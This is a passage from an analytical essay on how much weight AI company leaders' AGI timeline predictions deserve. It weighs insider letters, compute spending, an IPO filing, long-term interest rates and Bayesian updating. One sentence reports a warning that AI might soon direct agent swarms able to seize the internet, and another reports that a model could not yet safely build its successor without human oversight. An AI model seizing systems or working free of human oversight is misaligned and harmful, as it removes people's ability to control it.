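If Hassabis meant "two to three years" as an 80% range, widening it by the same factor on the lopsided curve used earlier gives about 1.4 to 4.3 years, or early 2028 to early 2031. This is only a rough guide, because the finance chiefs were predicting the stock market, not a technology they were building. Widening the range also doesn't correct a date that is too early. Todd's rule of thumb, that six months means six to 18, is meant to correct for that.

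AI companies can misjudge even their own finances. NTV reports that OpenAI will use about $45 billion of cash this year, roughly 80% more than it predicted in February. Its revenue last quarter was also about 20% below its target. Both forecasts covered less than a year and concerned spending and revenue, which the company partly controls.

### Is it all promotion?

Company leaders' behaviour in 2026 doesn't fit very well with the view, held by some sceptics, that leaders' dates are just advertising. If they were, we would expect leaders to talk up the benefits, keep quiet about the dangers and oppose anything that might slow them down.

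In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The next day, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

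In September, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He warned that AI might be only six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This seems unlikely to be mere advertising, since few companies promote themselves by asking the government to help slow their industry down.

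The sceptic can reply that warning about an AI's power also advertises it, since an AI that could take over the internet sounds like a product worth a trillion dollars. Quartz similarly read an essay Amodei published in January as partly a way of positioning the company. In the essay, he compared future AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times.

Signing the letter also required little sacrifice. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, reads it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a request to prepare for later coordination without changing pace now. A limit on every company could even benefit the leading ones by making it harder for rivals to catch up.

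Regulation had already begun to cost the companies money. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. A company in that position might prefer predictable international rules to sudden American ones, whatever it thinks about AGI.

In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That could be a sensible response to competition, but it also means that Anthropic has given up very little so far by calling for a slowdown.

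The sceptic's reply is more convincing for chief executives than for the hundreds of ordinary employees who signed, although many of them own shares too. The letter is decent evidence that many insiders expect AI to speed up AI research soon, but it gives no date and the signatories are a minority. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the roughly 1,200 eventual signatories would have been less than a quarter of its staff even if they had all worked there.

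Many of these people, then, probably believe the timelines they state and aren't only promoting their companies. But sincere people can still be wrong about dates, and we should expect founders of AI companies to be sincerely optimistic.

### Spending

Economists call an action a *costly signal* if it would be expensive for someone who didn't believe their own claims. Spending on computing power looks like a good example. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the deals. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

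Paying these sums doesn't require AGI, though. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, $450 billion is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was already running at about $67 billion a year. Anthropic would need more than that to cover its other costs and commitments. But a company that expected AGI in 2045 and strong demand for coding agents until then could have signed the same contracts.

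Sarma and colleagues add two reasons for caution. The companies that invest the most often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. They may also spend because they fear being second. If a rival's AGI could destroy a company's business, that company might build as many data centres at a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 as at a 60% chance.

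Decisions about staff can be just as ambiguous. NTV reports that Greg Brockman told OpenAI's employees in December that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, since two years is like an eternity in AI. Managers also asked staff to favour projects that would bring in money soon. A company might do this to pay for chips if it expected AGI in 2028, or to reassure shareholders if it had begun to doubt its timeline.

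### Share-offering documents

Investors can sue over false statements in the documents a company files to sell shares to the public, so these should contain less boasting than interviews. Of the two companies, only Anthropic has published such a document. It became public on 26 October 2026, and the share sale in November raised $81 billion, the largest ever. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and had set no listing date by 5 December. Brockman said in November that he thinks it will list in 2027, according to ПРАЙМ's *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026).

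Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's has 38 pages of them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the list also includes the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. The law gives companies a reason to mention every danger they can think of, so the list should not be treated as a forecast. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing because it wants to sound like a normal company.

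Statements about the present are more useful. In an updated version, Anthropic said that none of its current models had been found to cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that its warning about meeting the threshold soon concerned future models. UA.News also reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its next leading models without meaningful human oversight.

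That is far from the "country of geniuses" that Anthropic told the White House could arrive in late 2026 or 2027. Both statements could be true, because an AI might be able to build its successor before anyone could safely let it. But only the filing exposes Anthropic to shareholder lawsuits, which matters when choosing between them.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond prices reflect the forecasts of investors, most of whom have no AI to sell. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term *real* interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and people who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders.

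In an earlier forum version, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

A standard formula for the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is how fast their consumption grows, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows 2% a year, the rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 20% a year, the rate would be 21%.

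But a modest *chance* of that growth has a surprisingly small effect on long-term rates. Suppose AGI at the end of 2028 would permanently raise growth from 2% to 20% a year, and that investors expect no such jump otherwise. The table shows the real interest rate on a 30-year bond bought at the end of 2026, for different beliefs about AGI.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2028, according to investors | 30-year real interest rate |
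|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.5% |

A fixed payment in 2056 would be worth almost nothing to someone whose income had grown 20% a year for 28 years, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from futures without AGI. A 10% chance of AGI therefore lowers the bond's price by only about 10%, which raises the annual interest rate only slightly when spread over 30 years. A 10% chance of extinction gives almost the same rate, because the bond would be worth nothing if the investor died.

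Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't share the leaders' confidence, at least about AI that transforms the economy. But these rates can't show whether investors put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 1% or 10%, since government borrowing and central banks can easily move rates by 0.4 points.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. An extra dollar later is worth less to people if growth gives them more of what they already buy. But if growth brings new goods, such as a drug that adds ten healthy years, people have a reason to save for them, which would push interest rates down.

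A later test measured how rates changed when companies released major AI models. In 2023 and 2024, long-term American rates mostly fell around these releases. Under the formula, rates should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth was closer. The fall could also mean that investors became less worried about extinction, and the test covered few releases.

Markets may also be wrong. Someone who thinks 30-year rates are too low can bet against them, but might wait years for other investors to agree, and can't collect winnings if AI kills everyone. Most bond traders don't study AI, and even superforecasters underestimated its recent progress. Interest rates are therefore good evidence of what investors believe, but weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive.

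### When a target helps to fulfil itself

A target can also make AGI arrive sooner. If investors believe OpenAI will meet its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, they give the company more money to spend on chips and staff. It can then run more experiments and may reach the goal sooner. Rivals who believe the target may also spend more. The sums involved are large: Anthropic's $81 billion share offering would pay for 26 months of its SpaceXAI computing power at the full rate.

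More money can bring AGI forward only by a limited amount. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, doubling a company's computing power saves log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 years, or less than four months. Saving two years would take 100 times as much computing power. A target that attracts a lot of money could therefore help a company meet a date it would otherwise narrowly miss, but it couldn't bring AGI forward from 2040 to 2028 unless the money also paid for a breakthrough.

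Ambitious targets can backfire, too. Many technology shares fell sharply in December after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind on revenue. If a well-known AGI date passed without AGI, investors might become more reluctant to pay for the next round of data centres, which would slow progress. Early dates can also frighten governments into restricting the companies.

### How far to update

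A leader's statement is evidence for early AGI only if the leader is more likely to make it when early AGI is coming than when it isn't. Suppose you give AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2028. You think a certain leader would say "by 2028" in 90% of the worlds where that is true and in 60% of the worlds where it is false. If the leader says it, your new probability should be

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

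The leader would very likely say this if it were true, but would probably also say it if it were false, so the statement is only weak evidence. If the leader were four times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, your odds would rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or from a probability of 10% to about 31%. The statement might deserve that much weight if it came from a leader who had always given late dates or who would lose money by giving an early one.

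Using the same numbers, a leader's failure to predict early AGI can be more informative than a prediction of it. This leader would stay silent or give a later date in 10% of the worlds where AGI is coming by 2028 and 40% of the worlds where it isn't, so either response would lower a 10% probability of AGI by 2028 to 2.7%. A changed forecast is also more informative than a repeated one, so Hassabis's move from 2031–2036 to 2028–2029 is better evidence than another early date from Musk.

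Agreement between leaders is weaker evidence than it seems, because they see similar models, compete for the same investors and read each other's interviews. If five leaders each said "by 2028" and their statements were independent, the calculation would raise the probability from 10% to 46%. If they would all say the same thing anyway, the five statements provide no more evidence than one.

Giving weight to a leader's prediction can also count the same evidence twice. If your 10% already reflects METR's trend, and the leader's prediction is based on the same trend, the prediction adds very little new information.

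### Checks for a company's claim

Six checks help to decide how seriously to take a new prediction. The table applies them to two from 2026.

| Check | Altman in August: AGI before the end of 2026 | Anthropic's filing: it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: what has to happen? | OpenAI has a system that Altman considers AGI | AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about twice as fast |
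| Probability: how likely is it? | Not given | Not given |
| Deadline: by when? | 31 December 2026 | "Imminently" |
| Judge: who decides? | Altman | Anthropic |
| Past record: how did earlier claims turn out? | He admits he expected GPT-4 to disrupt business sooner | It admits it was sometimes slow to notice that development had sped up |
| Cost of being wrong: what does the speaker lose? | Mostly some credibility | Shareholders could sue if the statement was misleading |

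Altman's claim has a clear deadline but barely defines what would count as success. Anthropic's is much better defined, though it has no deadline. Neither claim has an independent judge, so either company could declare success on evidence that outsiders can't see.

Jack Clark estimates a roughly 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI will build its own successor without human help. His forecast does better on the first three checks. He would only need to name an outside group to judge it and let that group see the evidence.
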